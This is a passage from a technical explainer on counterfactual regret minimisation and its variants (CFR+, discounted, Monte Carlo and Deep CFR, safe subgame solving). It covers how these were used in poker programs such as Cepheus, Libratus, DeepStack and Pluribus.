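The proof takes q′(I) outside the sum over the situations in I, which is valid only if the alternative policy is equally likely to choose the actions leading to each of them. Perfect recall ensures this, because a player who remembers everything has made the same earlier choices in every situation they cannot tell apart. Without perfect recall, regret matching still keeps regret low at each information set, but total regret can remain high.

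*No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues, 2012) constructs a game in which this happens. Chance picks one of four situations with equal probability, two in group A and two in group B. Player 1 learns only the group and can pass, which ends the game with a payoff of 0, or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2, who sees everything, can stop the game or let it go on. If player 2 stops it, player 1 loses a fixed amount, say 0.6, in one situation of each group and gains the same amount in the other. If the game goes on, player 1 chooses left or right but has forgotten the group. In the situations that player 2 does not want to stop, left wins 1 and right loses 1 in group A, and the reverse holds in group B.

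CFR gets stuck in this game after two iterations:

1. Player 1 begins by choosing left and right equally often, and both have a counterfactual value of 0 because groups A and B balance out.
2. Player 2 learns to stop the game where this costs player 1 something, and to let it go on elsewhere.
3. Continuing now loses player 1 an average of 0.3 from either group, so player 1 learns always to pass.
4. Left and right still have equal values, so nothing changes in later iterations.

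Player 1 could have earned an average of 0.1 per game by continuing only from group B and always choosing right. The average regret therefore stays at 0.1 however long the program runs. The weights are calculated as if player 1 were equally likely to continue from either group, which hides the advantage of continuing only from B and then choosing right.

Forgetting can also be harmless, and it saves memory. Lanctot and colleagues studied a form of poker in which each player rolls a die in each of two betting rounds and the higher total wins. If the players forget their first roll and remember only the total, the number of regrets to store drops by 67%. Rolling a 1 and then a 5 leads to the same payoffs from then on as rolling a 4 and then a 2, and the opponent never sees the difference. Lanctot and colleagues proved that in games of this kind, which they called well-formed, CFR's average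 regret still goes to zero, even when measured in the original game where players forget nothing. The merged situations must have proportional payoffs and chance probabilities, and neither player may later be able to tell them apart. If the payoffs match only approximately, the bound on average regret gains a term that does not shrink with more iterations.

Lanctot and colleagues also tested games that the proof doesn't cover. In phantom tic-tac-toe, where players cannot see each other's moves, making players forget the order of their successful moves reduced memory use by 87%, but regret levelled off above zero. In Bluff, a dice game in which players bid on the hidden dice and can challenge each other's bids, remembering only the last eight bids reduced memory use by 85% and raised regret very slightly. The researchers note that CFR had also worked well in versions of Texas hold'em with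 imperfect recall, though no theory explained why.

### Memory and time

CFR stores two numbers for each action at each information set, the accumulated regret and the running total used to compute the average policy, so Kuhn poker needs 48 numbers. Memory grows with the number of information sets, while the time for a full iteration grows with the number of situations in the tree, which is usually much larger. Linear programming, the earlier standard method, can find an exact equilibrium, but Brown and Sandholm put its limit at about 10⁸ situations.

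Zinkevich and colleagues tested CFR on heads-up limit hold'em, which has almost 10¹⁸ situations. They solved smaller versions of the game in which the player could distinguish only a few groups of hands in each betting round. To save time, they dealt one random combination of groups in each iteration instead of going through them all. In the largest version, an iteration visited only 18,496 of the 1.6 trillion situations. The table gives exploitability within each smaller game in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, or mbb/g. A player who always folds loses 750 mbb/g.

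| Groups per round | Situations | Iterations | Computing time | Exploitability in the smaller game (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.45 billion | 100 million | 33 hours | 3.4 |
| 6 | 27.7 billion | 200 million | 75 hours | 3.1 |
| 8 | 276 billion | 750 million | 261 hours | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1,646 billion | 2 billion | 326 hours on four processors | 2.2 |

The number of iterations needed for a given accuracy grew in proportion to the number of information sets, whereas the general bound would suggest growth with its square. After 2 billion iterations in the largest game, the bound would still be more than 600 times the range of payoffs, even without the extra error from random deals, so it guarantees nothing useful here. CFR converged much faster than the theorem guarantees, which researchers could learn only by measuring exploitability. These measurements cover only opponents limited to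 the same groups of hands, so an opponent who distinguishes hands more finely might win more.

Solving limit hold'em without merging hands took far more computing resources. According to Brown and Sandholm, the researchers who essentially solved it with CFR+ used nearly 8 million core hours. Their data would have filled 262 tebibytes (about 288 trillion bytes), but they compressed it to 10.9 tebibytes. The program had to repeatedly decompress this data from disk and compress it again.

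## Faster, sampled and neural versions of counterfactual regret minimisation

In the Kuhn poker example, a large negative regret made the first player slow to resume bluffing. Some later versions of CFR shorten such delays by changing how they add up regrets. Others save time by visiting only part of the game tree in each iteration. A third group replaces the table of regrets with a neural network so that CFR can run on games too large to store.

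### Resetting and discounting regrets

CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin proposed in 2014, uses regret matching+ at every information set, so the running total Q(I, a) never falls below zero when the program adds the new regret r(I, a):

Q(I, a) = max( 0, Q(I, a) + r(I, a) )

In the earlier trace of rock-paper-scissors, both players opened with rock, which left scissors with a regret of −1. They then both played paper, which raised the regret for scissors by 1. Under regret matching, this brought it back to 0, and the players stayed with paper for another round. Under regret matching+, it would have started from 0 and reached 1, the same as paper, so the players would have begun to use scissors a round earlier.

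CFR+ also gives iteration t a weight of t in the average policy, so the poor policies from early iterations count for less. Brown and Sandholm report that CFR+ is often at least ten times faster than CFR. The proven rate for both is 1/√T, but the exploitability of CFR+ usually falls faster than 1/T. Brown and Sandholm give a counterexample with only two actions per player, in which CFR+ converges more slowly than 1/T.

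Theory does not fully explain why CFR+ is so fast, and its proven bound is twice as high as that of CFR. In *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) partly explained its speed by bounding its tracking regret, which compares a player with an alternative that may switch actions over time instead of repeating one.

CFR+ still gives every iteration equal weight in the regrets, which slows it down when some actions are terrible. Suppose a player chooses between payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000. The first policy is uniform and averages about −333,333, so the first two actions each gain a regret of about 333,333, which dwarfs the difference of 1 between them. Brown and Sandholm calculate that CFR and CFR+ need 471,407 iterations before they always choose the best action. Linear CFR, which gives iteration t a weight of t in both the regrets and the average policy,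 needs 970.

Discounted CFR generalises this idea with three parameters. After iteration t, the program multiplies

- positive regrets by t^α / (t^α + 1),
- negative regrets by t^β / (t^β + 1),
- the totals for the average policy by (t / (t + 1))^γ.

Brown and Sandholm found that the best values vary from game to game, but that α = 3/2, β = 0 and γ = 2 did consistently well. The other versions correspond to different settings:

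| Version | α, β, γ | Positive regrets | Negative regrets | Weight of iteration t in the average policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | ∞, ∞, 0 | kept in full | kept in full | 1 |
| CFR+ (with squared weights) | ∞, −∞, 2 | kept in full | reset to 0 | t² |
| Linear CFR | 1, 1, 1 | 91% kept after iteration 10 | 91% kept after iteration 10 | t |
| Discounted CFR | 3/2, 0, 2 | 97% kept after iteration 10 | halved every time | t² |

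Brown and Sandholm compared these methods on four endgames of no-limit hold'em and on a small version of Goofspiel, a game where players bid cards for prizes. Discounted CFR matched CFR+ in Goofspiel and usually beat it by a factor of 2 or 3 in poker. Linear CFR did especially well in the two endgames that began with only $500 in the pot, where a player could lose up to $20,000 on a bad bet. It did poorly in Goofspiel, which probably has no mistakes that large, and over very long runs it fell behind CFR+. Combining linear weights with the reset to zero did worse than either change alone.

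The proven bounds are a poor guide to these results. The bound for linear CFR is about 1.15 times CFR's, the bound for CFR+ is twice CFR's, and the bound for discounted CFR is about six times CFR's. Discounted CFR thus has the weakest guarantee of the four, yet it was the most reliable in the tests.

### Predicting regrets and pruning branches

Regret matching responds only to past payoffs. Predictive variants add a forecast of the next iteration's regrets before they compute the policy. The usual forecast is that the latest regrets will repeat, so the latest iteration counts twice when choosing the next policy but only once in the running total. If the opponent's policy changes slowly, the forecast is nearly right and the player adapts an iteration early. Predictive CFR+ combines the forecast with running regret totals that are never allowed to fall below zero.

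Brown and Sandholm tested the forecast under the name optimistic regret matching. It improved linear CFR in the two endgames with the most costly mistakes but made it worse in the other two. It made discounted CFR worse in all four.

Pruning saves time by skipping parts of the tree, such as the branches described earlier that the opponent never enters. Brown and Sandholm's regret-based pruning also skips branches that the player being updated has stopped entering. If an action has a regret of −50 and can gain at most 4 per iteration, the player cannot choose it again for at least twelve iterations, so the program can skip everything that follows it until then. The program then makes up for the missed iterations in one pass by computing a best response within the branch to the opponent's average policy over those iterations.

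Their newer version, Total RBP, computes this best response against the opponent's average strategy over all iterations so far. The program can then discard the old regrets in the branch and free the memory. Brown and Sandholm proved that in the long run the program has to store only actions that belong to a best response to some equilibrium. In their experiments this reduced memory use about tenfold, and by more in larger games. The early iterations still need memory for the whole game unless the program starts from the solution of a smaller game.

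Pruning works badly with CFR+ and with the recommended form of discounted CFR (β = 0), because a bad action's regret never falls far enough below zero for the algorithm to skip that action for many iterations. For programs that prune, Brown and Sandholm suggest β = 1/2, which lets negative regrets keep getting more negative. This setting did about as well as β = 0 in the poker endgames but noticeably worse in Goofspiel.

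### The near-solution of limit hold'em

In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues used CFR+ to solve heads-up limit hold'em almost exactly. No one had done this before for an imperfect-information game that people play competitively and that cannot be solved by hand. The game has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, or 1.38 × 10¹³ after merging those that differ only by symmetries such as swapping suits. Earlier researchers had solved simplified versions with up to 3.8 × 10¹⁰ information sets.

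Bowling and colleagues split the game into 110,565 parts and distributed them over 200 computers with 24 cores each. One iteration took 61 minutes on average. After 1,579 iterations and 68.5 days, the resulting policy, Cepheus, had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g. They calculated this from an exact best response in the full game.

Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially weakly solved". A game is weakly solved when someone has found a policy for each player that secures at least the value of the game from the starting position. "Essentially" allows for an error too small to detect in a human lifetime. They imagined someone playing a perfect best response for 70 years, 12 hours a day and 200 hands an hour, or about 61 million hands. The standard deviation is about 5 big blinds for a single hand, and so about 0.64 mbb/g for the lifetime average. A player with a true advantage of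 1.05 mbb/g would still have a one in twenty chance of finishing behind. Bowling and colleagues therefore set the threshold at 1 mbb/g.

The solution also showed that the dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g. As dealer, Cepheus opens with a call only 0.06% of the time, which supports the conventional advice to raise or fold.

As with the smaller versions of limit hold'em, the general CFR bound is too loose to be useful here. After 1,579 iterations it is more than ten trillion big blinds per hand. The usual theorem also does not apply to Cepheus, because Cepheus is the final policy rather than an average policy. In an extended version of the article, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) explain that they also computed an average policy but discarded it because it was more exploitable than the final one. The last iterate of regret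 matching+ does not always approach equilibrium, so the exploitability of CFR+'s final policy has to be measured in each game.

### Sampling the game tree

Monte Carlo CFR visits only a random part of the game tree in each iteration, so each iteration takes far less computation but the regrets are noisy. If the program samples an end point z with probability q(z), it divides z's contribution to the counterfactual values by q(z). This importance weighting compensates for the iterations that miss z, so the estimates are correct on average.

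In external sampling, the program follows every action of the player it is updating, but samples only one action whenever chance or the opponent acts. It draws these actions from their actual probabilities, which also appear in the counterfactual value, so they cancel and leave no importance weight. For example, in the first iteration of Kuhn poker, an average of one traversal in six reaches the decision where the second player holds a queen and faces a bet. If the opponent has a jack, calling earns 2 and folding −1, so the sampled regret for calling is 1.5. If the opponent has a king, it is −0.5. The two cards are equally likely, so the average over all traversals is (1.5 − 0.5) / 12 = 1/12, the exact regret found earlier.

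Outcome sampling follows a single path through the game, so it also samples the player's own action. If the program samples calls and folds equally often, it doubles the payoff of the action it tries and records 0 for the other. The estimated regret for calling against a jack is then 2 after a sampled call and 1 after a sampled fold, while against a king it is −2 after a call and 1 after a fold. The averages are still 1.5 against a jack and −0.5 against a king, but the individual estimates vary more.

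The variance grows quickly in longer games because the probabilities of the player's own sampled actions multiply. With ten decisions and three equally likely actions at each, a given sequence of the player's actions is sampled on average once in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 games, and its payoff is multiplied by 59,049 to compensate. If that payoff is u, the estimate has the right mean, but its variance is 59,048 × u². With twenty decisions, the weight would be about 3.5 billion. External sampling avoids these weights, but in the ten-decision game it has to follow all 59,049 sequences in every traversal, and this approach becomes impractical in games with many actions.

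*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) restates the guarantee for external sampling. With probability at least 1 − ρ, a player's total regret is at most (1 + √(2/ρ)) times the general bound for CFR. For 95% confidence (ρ = 0.05), this factor is about 7.3.

Some of the faster updates lose their advantage under sampling. Brown and Sandholm cite earlier work in which the changes in CFR+ did not improve Monte Carlo CFR. One likely reason is that resetting a regret to zero erases the effect of unlucky samples but not of lucky ones. Linear weights did help in their own tests, where the program reduced the old regrets after every 10 million nodes it visited.

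### Deep CFR

Monte Carlo CFR still keeps regrets for every information set it visits, and it learns nothing about the ones it has not visited. Deep CFR replaces the table with a neural network that takes the visible cards and the betting so far as input and predicts a regret for each action. Similar situations then share what the program has learned, without anyone deciding in advance which ones to merge. The method works as follows:

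1. The program makes a fixed number of traversals for one player by external sampling. At each information set it visits, regret matching turns the network's predictions into a policy. If no prediction is positive, the program picks the action with the highest one.
2. At the updated player's information sets, the program stores the sampled regrets in a memory. At the opponent's, it stores the opponent's current policy in a second memory.
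3. The program trains a new regret network from scratch to predict all the regrets in the player's memory, including those from earlier iterations. It minimises the squared error and gives samples from iteration t a weight of t, as in linear CFR.
4. It repeats these steps for the other player and then starts the next iteration.
5. After the last iteration, it trains an average-policy network on the second memory. This network is the finished agent.

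Training on old samples replaces adding up regrets. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean of the samples. Since the program samples every action equally often at a given information set, the means are proportional to the sums, and regret matching depends only on the proportions. The second memory similarly weights the average policy correctly, because the opponent's own policy determines how often the program reaches each of the opponent's information sets.

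Brown and colleagues tested Deep CFR on flop hold'em, a version of limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round and has more than a billion information sets. Their network had 98,948 parameters, and each memory held 40 million samples. Deep CFR reached an exploitability of about 18.5 mbb/g, compared with 23.5 for neural fictitious self-play, an earlier method in which each player learns a best response to the opponent's average policy. An ordinary table of regrets was about as exploitable as Deep CFR when the game's situations were sorted into 3.6 million groups using expert knowledge of poker.

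Final exploitability rose by about 50% when Brown and colleagues kept training one network instead of starting afresh, and by about the same amount when the program played uniformly whenever no predicted regret was positive. When a memory fills up, the program replaces samples at random so that every sample collected so far is equally likely to remain. When they kept only the most recent samples instead, exploitability began to rise once the memory was full.

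In full limit hold'em, Brown and colleagues measured only match results. Deep CFR beat neural fictitious self-play by 43 mbb/g and lost by 11 mbb/g to a table-based policy that sorted situations into 330 million groups.

### How network error enters the guarantee

Brown and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1 − ρ, a player's average regret in Deep CFR after T iterations of K traversals each is at most

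( 1 + √(2/(ρK)) ) × Δ × |I| × √|A| / √T + 4 × |I| × √( |A| × Δ × ε )

The first term is the usual one for sampling and shrinks with more iterations. The second term does not shrink with more iterations and depends on ε, the amount by which the network's squared error on the stored samples exceeds the lowest error any function could achieve on them.

The second term is far too large to be useful in practice. In flop hold'em, each player has about 500 million information sets and at most three actions. If payoffs are scaled to a range of 1, average regret can be at most 1, but ε would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁹ for the second term to be less than that.

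No one can calculate ε in a large game either. Even a perfect network has some training error, because the samples at an information set depend on cards and actions the player cannot see. In the Kuhn poker example, the sampled regret for calling with a queen is either 1.5 or −0.5, so the best prediction is 0.5, which still has a squared error of 1. Separating this unavoidable error from the network's own mistakes requires knowing the true mean at every information set. In flop hold'em, a memory of 40 million samples covers at most 4% of the information sets at any time, and most of those have too few samples to give a reliable mean. A high training error alone therefore cannot be used to tell whether the samples are noisy or the network is bad.

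The theorem's proof also assumes that the memories never fill up and covers only equal weighting of iterations, whereas the experiments used linear weights and memories that did fill up. The proof also leaves out any error in the average-policy network, which is the network that plays the game.

### Single Deep CFR, DREAM and ESCHER

*Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) removed the average-policy network from Deep CFR. It keeps the regret networks from all iterations, picks one at random before each game and uses it for the whole game. The probability of picking the network from iteration t is proportional to t. As explained earlier, playing this way is equivalent to using the average policy. If the regret networks were perfect, Single Deep CFR would reproduce the average policy exactly, whereas Deep CFR's second memory can miss information sets or represent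 them in the wrong proportions.

The networks take up little space, at less than 400 kilobytes each. In a variant of flop hold'em with five shared cards instead of three, the networks needed 120 megabytes in total, while each policy memory in Deep CFR needed about 25 gigabytes. Single Deep CFR won matches against Deep CFR in this game and was less exploitable in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards. When Steinberger kept only a random selection of up to 1,000 networks in Leduc, exploitability stopped falling and oscillated.

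Steinberger also compared the two average policies in the larger game when both methods used the same regret networks. Their action probabilities differed by a total of 0.012 at the first decision and 0.175 after five actions. The average-policy network thus made larger errors deeper in the game, where it had fewer samples to learn from.

DREAM, which Steinberger, Lerer and Brown introduced in 2020, replaces external sampling with outcome sampling. The program can then learn by playing games from start to finish, without going back to try other actions. To reduce the extra variance, DREAM trains another network to predict the payoff of each action, given what both players know. For an action it did not sample, it uses the prediction. For the action it sampled, it uses

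prediction + (observed payoff − prediction) / probability of sampling the action

If the predictions are exact, the correction is zero. In the Kuhn poker example, the estimated regret for calling against a jack would then be 1.5 every time, instead of sometimes 2 and sometimes 1. Inaccurate predictions leave the estimate correct on average but noisier. DREAM still needs importance weights for the player's earlier actions, so long games remain difficult.

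ESCHER, which McAleer, Farina, Lanctot and Sandholm introduced in 2022, removes the importance weights. It also trains a network to predict payoffs from what both players know, but it computes an action's regret as the action's predicted payoff minus that of the current policy. The player being updated samples actions from a policy that stays fixed throughout training, while the opponent uses its current policy. How often the program reaches an information set therefore varies between iterations only with the opponent's play, which matches the weighting in counterfactual regret. The fixed policy multiplies all the regrets at an information set by the same constant, which does not affect regret matching. However, errors in the predicted payoffs carry over into the regrets, because ESCHER, unlike DREAM, does not correct the predictions with the observed payoff.

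## Abstraction and real-time solving in poker programs

CFR+ could nearly solve limit hold'em because every bet has a fixed size. In no-limit hold'em, a player can bet any whole number of chips above a minimum, up to all they have left. In research matches, each player usually starts every hand with 20,000 chips and the big blind is 100. With these settings, the game has about 10¹⁴⁷ times as many information sets as the limit version. For years, programs solved a much smaller game, called an abstraction, before play began and used its solution in the real game. The programs that beat professionals in 2016 and 2017 also computed new policies during play for the part of the game they had reached.

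### Merging hands and rounding bets

In hold'em, each player receives two private cards. Three public cards follow, then a fourth and a fifth, and players bet after each deal, including the first. Card abstraction merges hands that seem to call for similar play. A common method compares how likely each hand is to end up weak, middling or strong, so it separates a hand that is average now but may become very strong from one that will stay average. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a no-limit version of flop hold'em as its test game. After the public cards appear, this game has 1,286,792 information sets for each sequence of bets, and the program merges these into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups.

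Action abstraction keeps only a few bets, such as the size of the pot or all the player's chips. According to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), merging hands and dropping bets together shrink no-limit hold'em from 10¹⁶⁰ situations to about 10¹⁴. If an opponent makes a bet that the abstraction lacks, the program translates it into a nearby one. For example, it may respond to a bet of 101 chips as if it were 100.

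Opponents can exploit this rounding. If the pot holds 100 chips in the last round and the program is built to handle only bets of 100 and 200, it should call just often enough that bluffs break even, which is half the time against 100 and a third of the time against 200. When an opponent bluffs with 151 chips, the program treats the bet as 200 and folds two times in three, so the bluff earns an average of 2/3 × 100 − 1/3 × 151, or about 16 chips. With a winning hand, the opponent can bet 149, which the program treats as 100 and calls half the time, although it should call only 40% of the time. Better translation methods choose at random between the two nearest sizes, which can correct the calling rate in this simple case, but the program still plans any later play for a pot of the wrong size.

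CFR's guarantee covers only opponents who stay within the abstraction, so even an exact equilibrium of the abstraction can be highly exploitable in the real game. If an abstraction of rock-paper-scissors drops scissors, its only equilibrium is for both players to always choose paper. This policy has an exploitability of 0 in the abstraction but 1 in the real game, where an opponent can beat it every time with scissors.

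An abstraction may give a good estimate of a game's value even when the policies computed from it are exploitable. In flop hold'em, Brown and Sandholm found that the second player should win about 37 mbb/g, and an abstraction 0.02% of the size of the full game gave an estimate of 35 mbb/g. But a best response won 112 mbb/g against the abstraction's policy for the first player and 21 mbb/g against its policy for the second, an average exploitability of 66.5 mbb/g.

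Leaving out bet sizes can make a policy easy to exploit even when the program merges no hands. Moravčík and colleagues used about 14 years of processor time to compute a policy that distinguished every hand but allowed only pot-sized and all-in bets. A simple search for weaknesses lost to this policy when limited to the same bets, but won 2,403 mbb/g when it could choose from 56 bet sizes.

### Why part of a game cannot be solved alone

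A program could avoid much of this loss by solving the rest of the hand in more detail once the public cards and the betting so far are known. Chess programs do something similar when they search only from the current position. But in a game with hidden information, the right policy for one part of the game can depend on what players could have earned in other parts.

Brown and Sandholm show this with a coin-toss game between an owner, who sees how the coin lands, and a guesser, who does not. The owner can sell the coin, which earns 0.5 on average if it shows heads and −0.5 if it shows tails. Otherwise the owner plays, and the guesser names a side. The owner loses 1 if the guess is correct and wins 1 if it is wrong.

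If the guesser always names heads, the owner sells heads and plays tails, averaging (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. If the guesser always names tails, the owner plays heads and sells tails, averaging 0.25. If the guesser names heads with probability p, playing earns the owner 1 − 2p with heads and 2p − 1 with tails. At p = 1/4 these payoffs are 0.5 and −0.5, the same as from selling, so the owner averages 0 whatever they do. The guesser can't improve on this, because the owner can guarantee an average of 0 by always selling.

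If heads and tails swap their sale values, the guesser should choose heads three-quarters of the time. The guessing part of the game does not change, so analysing it alone cannot give the right probability.

### Safe subgame solving

A subgame is the part of the game that can follow from the current public situation. Poker programs usually have a rough precomputed policy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and solve subgames to improve on it. In the coin game, suppose the blueprint has the owner play three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. When the owner plays, the guesser names heads half the time and tails a quarter of the time. The rest of the time the guesser gives up, and the owner earns 1. Against this guesser, playing earns the owner an average of 0 with heads and 0.5 with tails. The owner does best to sell heads and play tails, which earns 0.5 on average.

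The simplest approach, which Brown and Sandholm call unsafe subgame solving, assumes that the owner has followed the blueprint up to this point. A coin in play then shows heads with probability 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 3/5, so the guesser always names heads. An owner who never plays a heads coin can now average 0.75, so the approach has made the guesser more exploitable.

Safe methods don't rely on assumptions about how the opponent has played. In resolving, which Burch, Johanson and Bowling proposed in 2014, the program solves a modified subgame. The owner can either enter the guessing part or take a fixed payoff equal to what playing would have earned against the blueprint, here 0 with heads and 0.5 with tails. The guesser can hold the owner to these payoffs by keeping to the blueprint, so a solution never lets the owner earn more, and the guesser's exploitability can't rise. Any p from 1/2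 to 3/4 meets both limits, but the blueprint does too, so resolving may bring no improvement.

A later method, maxmargin, maximises the smallest gain over the blueprint. In the coin game this gives p = 5/8, which keeps the owner's expected payoff 0.25 below the limit on each side of the coin. Brown and Sandholm's reach subgame solving also accounts for what the opponent could have earned by acting differently earlier. An owner who plays heads has given up a sale worth 0.5, so the guesser can let the owner earn up to 0.5 with heads. Maximising the smallest gain under these limits gives p = 1/2.

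| Guesser's policy | Probability of naming heads | Owner earns by playing heads | Owner earns by playing tails | Owner's best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 (gives up 1/4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe solving | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Maxmargin with reach | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Equilibrium | 1/4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

If the opponent's mistake can lead to several subgames, the program has to divide the allowance among them. Otherwise it could concede the full allowance in each one, and the opponent's move would no longer be a mistake.

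Brown and Sandholm compared these methods in flop hold'em. They started from blueprints with different numbers of card groups and solved the subgames after the public cards without merging any hands. The table gives exploitability in mbb/g for the larger of their two versions of the game:

| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
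| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Resolving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Maxmargin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Reach solving with estimated values | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

Unsafe solving did well with the two coarser blueprints but made the best one almost ten times as exploitable. The method in the last row replaces the opponent's payoffs against the blueprint with estimates of what they would earn if both players played well, and allows for errors in these estimates. The result could in principle be more exploitable than the blueprint, but abstractions estimate values well enough that exploitability fell a long way in these tests. For maxmargin with estimated values, Brown and Sandholm proved that exploitability is at most the lowest level attainable by changing only the strategy in the subgames, plus twice the largest error in the estimates.

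Subgame solving also removes the need to translate bets. When the opponent makes a bet outside the program's abstraction, the program adds it to the game and solves what follows, and it can repeat this for later bets. Brown and Sandholm call this nested solving. They tested it in a form of flop hold'em with bets of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 times the pot, where one player's abstraction lacked the 0.75 bet. Nested solving reduced that player's exploitability to 119 mbb/g, from 1,465 mbb/g with the leading translation method.

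### Libratus

Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm developed at Carnegie Mellon University, combined a detailed blueprint strategy for the early betting rounds with nested solving for the later ones. It computed the blueprint with a version of Monte Carlo CFR that skipped actions with very negative regret. From the third betting round onwards, it used CFR+ to solve the rest of the hand after every opponent bet, without grouping different hands together.

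In the first two rounds, Libratus still rounded unexpected bets, and its opponents could probe for sizes that it handled badly. Each night, a third, self-improving component (Brown and Sandholm, 2017, *Libratus*) extended the blueprint by computing responses to bet sizes that the professionals had used and the abstraction lacked. Libratus did not model the professionals' weaknesses, so these additions did not move its policy away from equilibrium.

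In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four leading specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em, who shared $200,000 according to their results. Libratus won by 147 mbb/g, a margin statistically significant at the 99.98% level. Two years earlier, a team of professionals had beaten Claudico, a program based on abstraction, by 91 mbb/g. Libratus's strategy was repaired during the match, which makes the match a weaker test of exploitability, because a weakness that the players found one day might be gone the next. Carnegie Mellon University reports that Libratus used about 15 million core hours to develop its policies and 1,400 processor cores during play.

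### DeepStack

DeepStack, from a group at the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, has no blueprint. It solves a new subgame at every decision and keeps only two lists between decisions. One gives the probability that DeepStack would hold each possible hand after playing as it has. The other limits what the opponent may earn with each hand they could hold, as in safe solving. Each decision works as follows:

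1. The program builds a small tree from the current situation, usually to the end of the betting round. The tree includes folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all in.
2. It solves this tree with a version of CFR, giving the opponent the option of taking the payoffs in the second list.
3. Where the tree stops before the end of the game, a neural network estimates the value of every hand for both players. It takes the pot, the public cards and the probabilities of both players' hands as input.
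4. The program chooses an action at random from the resulting policy, updates the two lists and discards the rest of the solution.

Unlike a chess program, which evaluates a position on its own, DeepStack's network also needs the probabilities of the hands each player may hold, because the value of a hand depends on them. These probabilities change whenever CFR changes the policies, so the program calls the network again in every iteration. Moravčík and colleagues trained one network on ten million random situations after the fourth public card, which they solved with CFR+. They then used this network to solve a million earlier situations and trained another network on those. DeepStack starts each search tree from the actual situation, so it never has to translate the opponent's bets.

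They proved that if every value from the network has an error below ε and each solution takes T iterations, exploitability is less than

k₁ × ε + k₂ / √T

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. The program they tested doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Its trees leave out most bets, which Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge voids the guarantee. The theorem also needs a limit on the network's error in every situation, while tests on sample situations give only an average.

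In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack. The organisers asked each to play 3,000 hands within four weeks and offered the best three prizes of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars. DeepStack won by 492 mbb/g. Moravčík and colleagues also estimated the win rate with a method that removes much of the luck of the cards, and got 486 mbb/g with a margin of error of 40. Of the 11 players who finished their 3,000 hands, 10 lost by a statistically significant amount.

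DeepStack's average win rate overstates its advantage over strong players. Two of the players who finished lost more than 1,000 mbb/g, although they would have lost only 750 by folding every hand. The best four lost between 70 and 170. Libratus faced stronger opponents, who had far more hands in which to look for weaknesses.

### Pluribus and games with six players

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, by Brown and Sandholm, presents Pluribus, a program that extends this approach to six-player no-limit hold'em. Pluribus computed a blueprint by playing against copies of itself and searched for a better policy during play. Carnegie Mellon University reports that the blueprint took 12,400 core hours to compute, less than a thousandth of what Libratus used.

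Pluribus searches only a few moves ahead. It assumes that each player can then choose among the blueprint policy and versions of it that fold, call or raise more often, so it has to find a policy that works against all of them. If it assumed that everyone would follow one fixed policy after that point, it might choose a plan that works only against that policy.

Pluribus first won in games where one human faced five copies of the program. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reports that one copy then played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 15 who had each won at least $1 million in tournaments. Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/g). Brown and Sandholm give a standard error of 25 mbb/g after adjusting for luck, so a program that only broke even would have about a 3% chance of doing this well.

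Pluribus has no theoretical guarantee against losing, because an equilibrium policy provides one only in two-player zero-sum games. The match therefore supports the claim that Pluribus beats strong professionals who play independently, but it does not bound how much opponents could win if they adapted to it together.

### ReBeL and Student of Games

ReBeL (2020), by Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, builds on the earlier card game in which players announce their probabilities to a referee. It treats the public information and the probabilities of each player's possible hands as a position in a game without hidden information. ReBeL can then learn the way chess and Go programs do, by searching from these positions in self-play and training its networks on the results. DeepStack's developers had to generate random situations for training instead.

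ReBeL's theorem bounds exploitability in two-player zero-sum games in terms of the network's largest error and the number of CFR iterations. The theorem requires the program to pick a search iteration at random and follow its policy. The opponent can't know which iteration was picked, so ReBeL doesn't need the safe-solving limits during play. In no-limit hold'em, ReBeL beat Dong Kim, one of the four specialists who had faced Libratus, by 165 mbb/g over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69. As with DeepStack, no one can check the network's largest error in a game of this size, and the program considered only a few bet sizes.

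Student of Games (2023), by Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, uses one learning method for chess, Go, no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a hidden fugitive. Its search, growing-tree CFR, alternates between solving a small tree and adding promising branches to it. This lets the program concentrate on the important branches in games such as chess and Go, where a fixed lookahead would have too many. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, note that this search would find an exact equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game given unlimited time. With limited time, the guarantee again depends on accurate value estimates.

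### Searching when there are too many hidden states

All these programs rely on hold'em having little hidden information. Players see every bet, and the only hidden facts are each opponent's two private cards, which can form 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 hands. A program can therefore store a probability and a value for each hand. The two players' hands together have at most about 1.6 million combinations.

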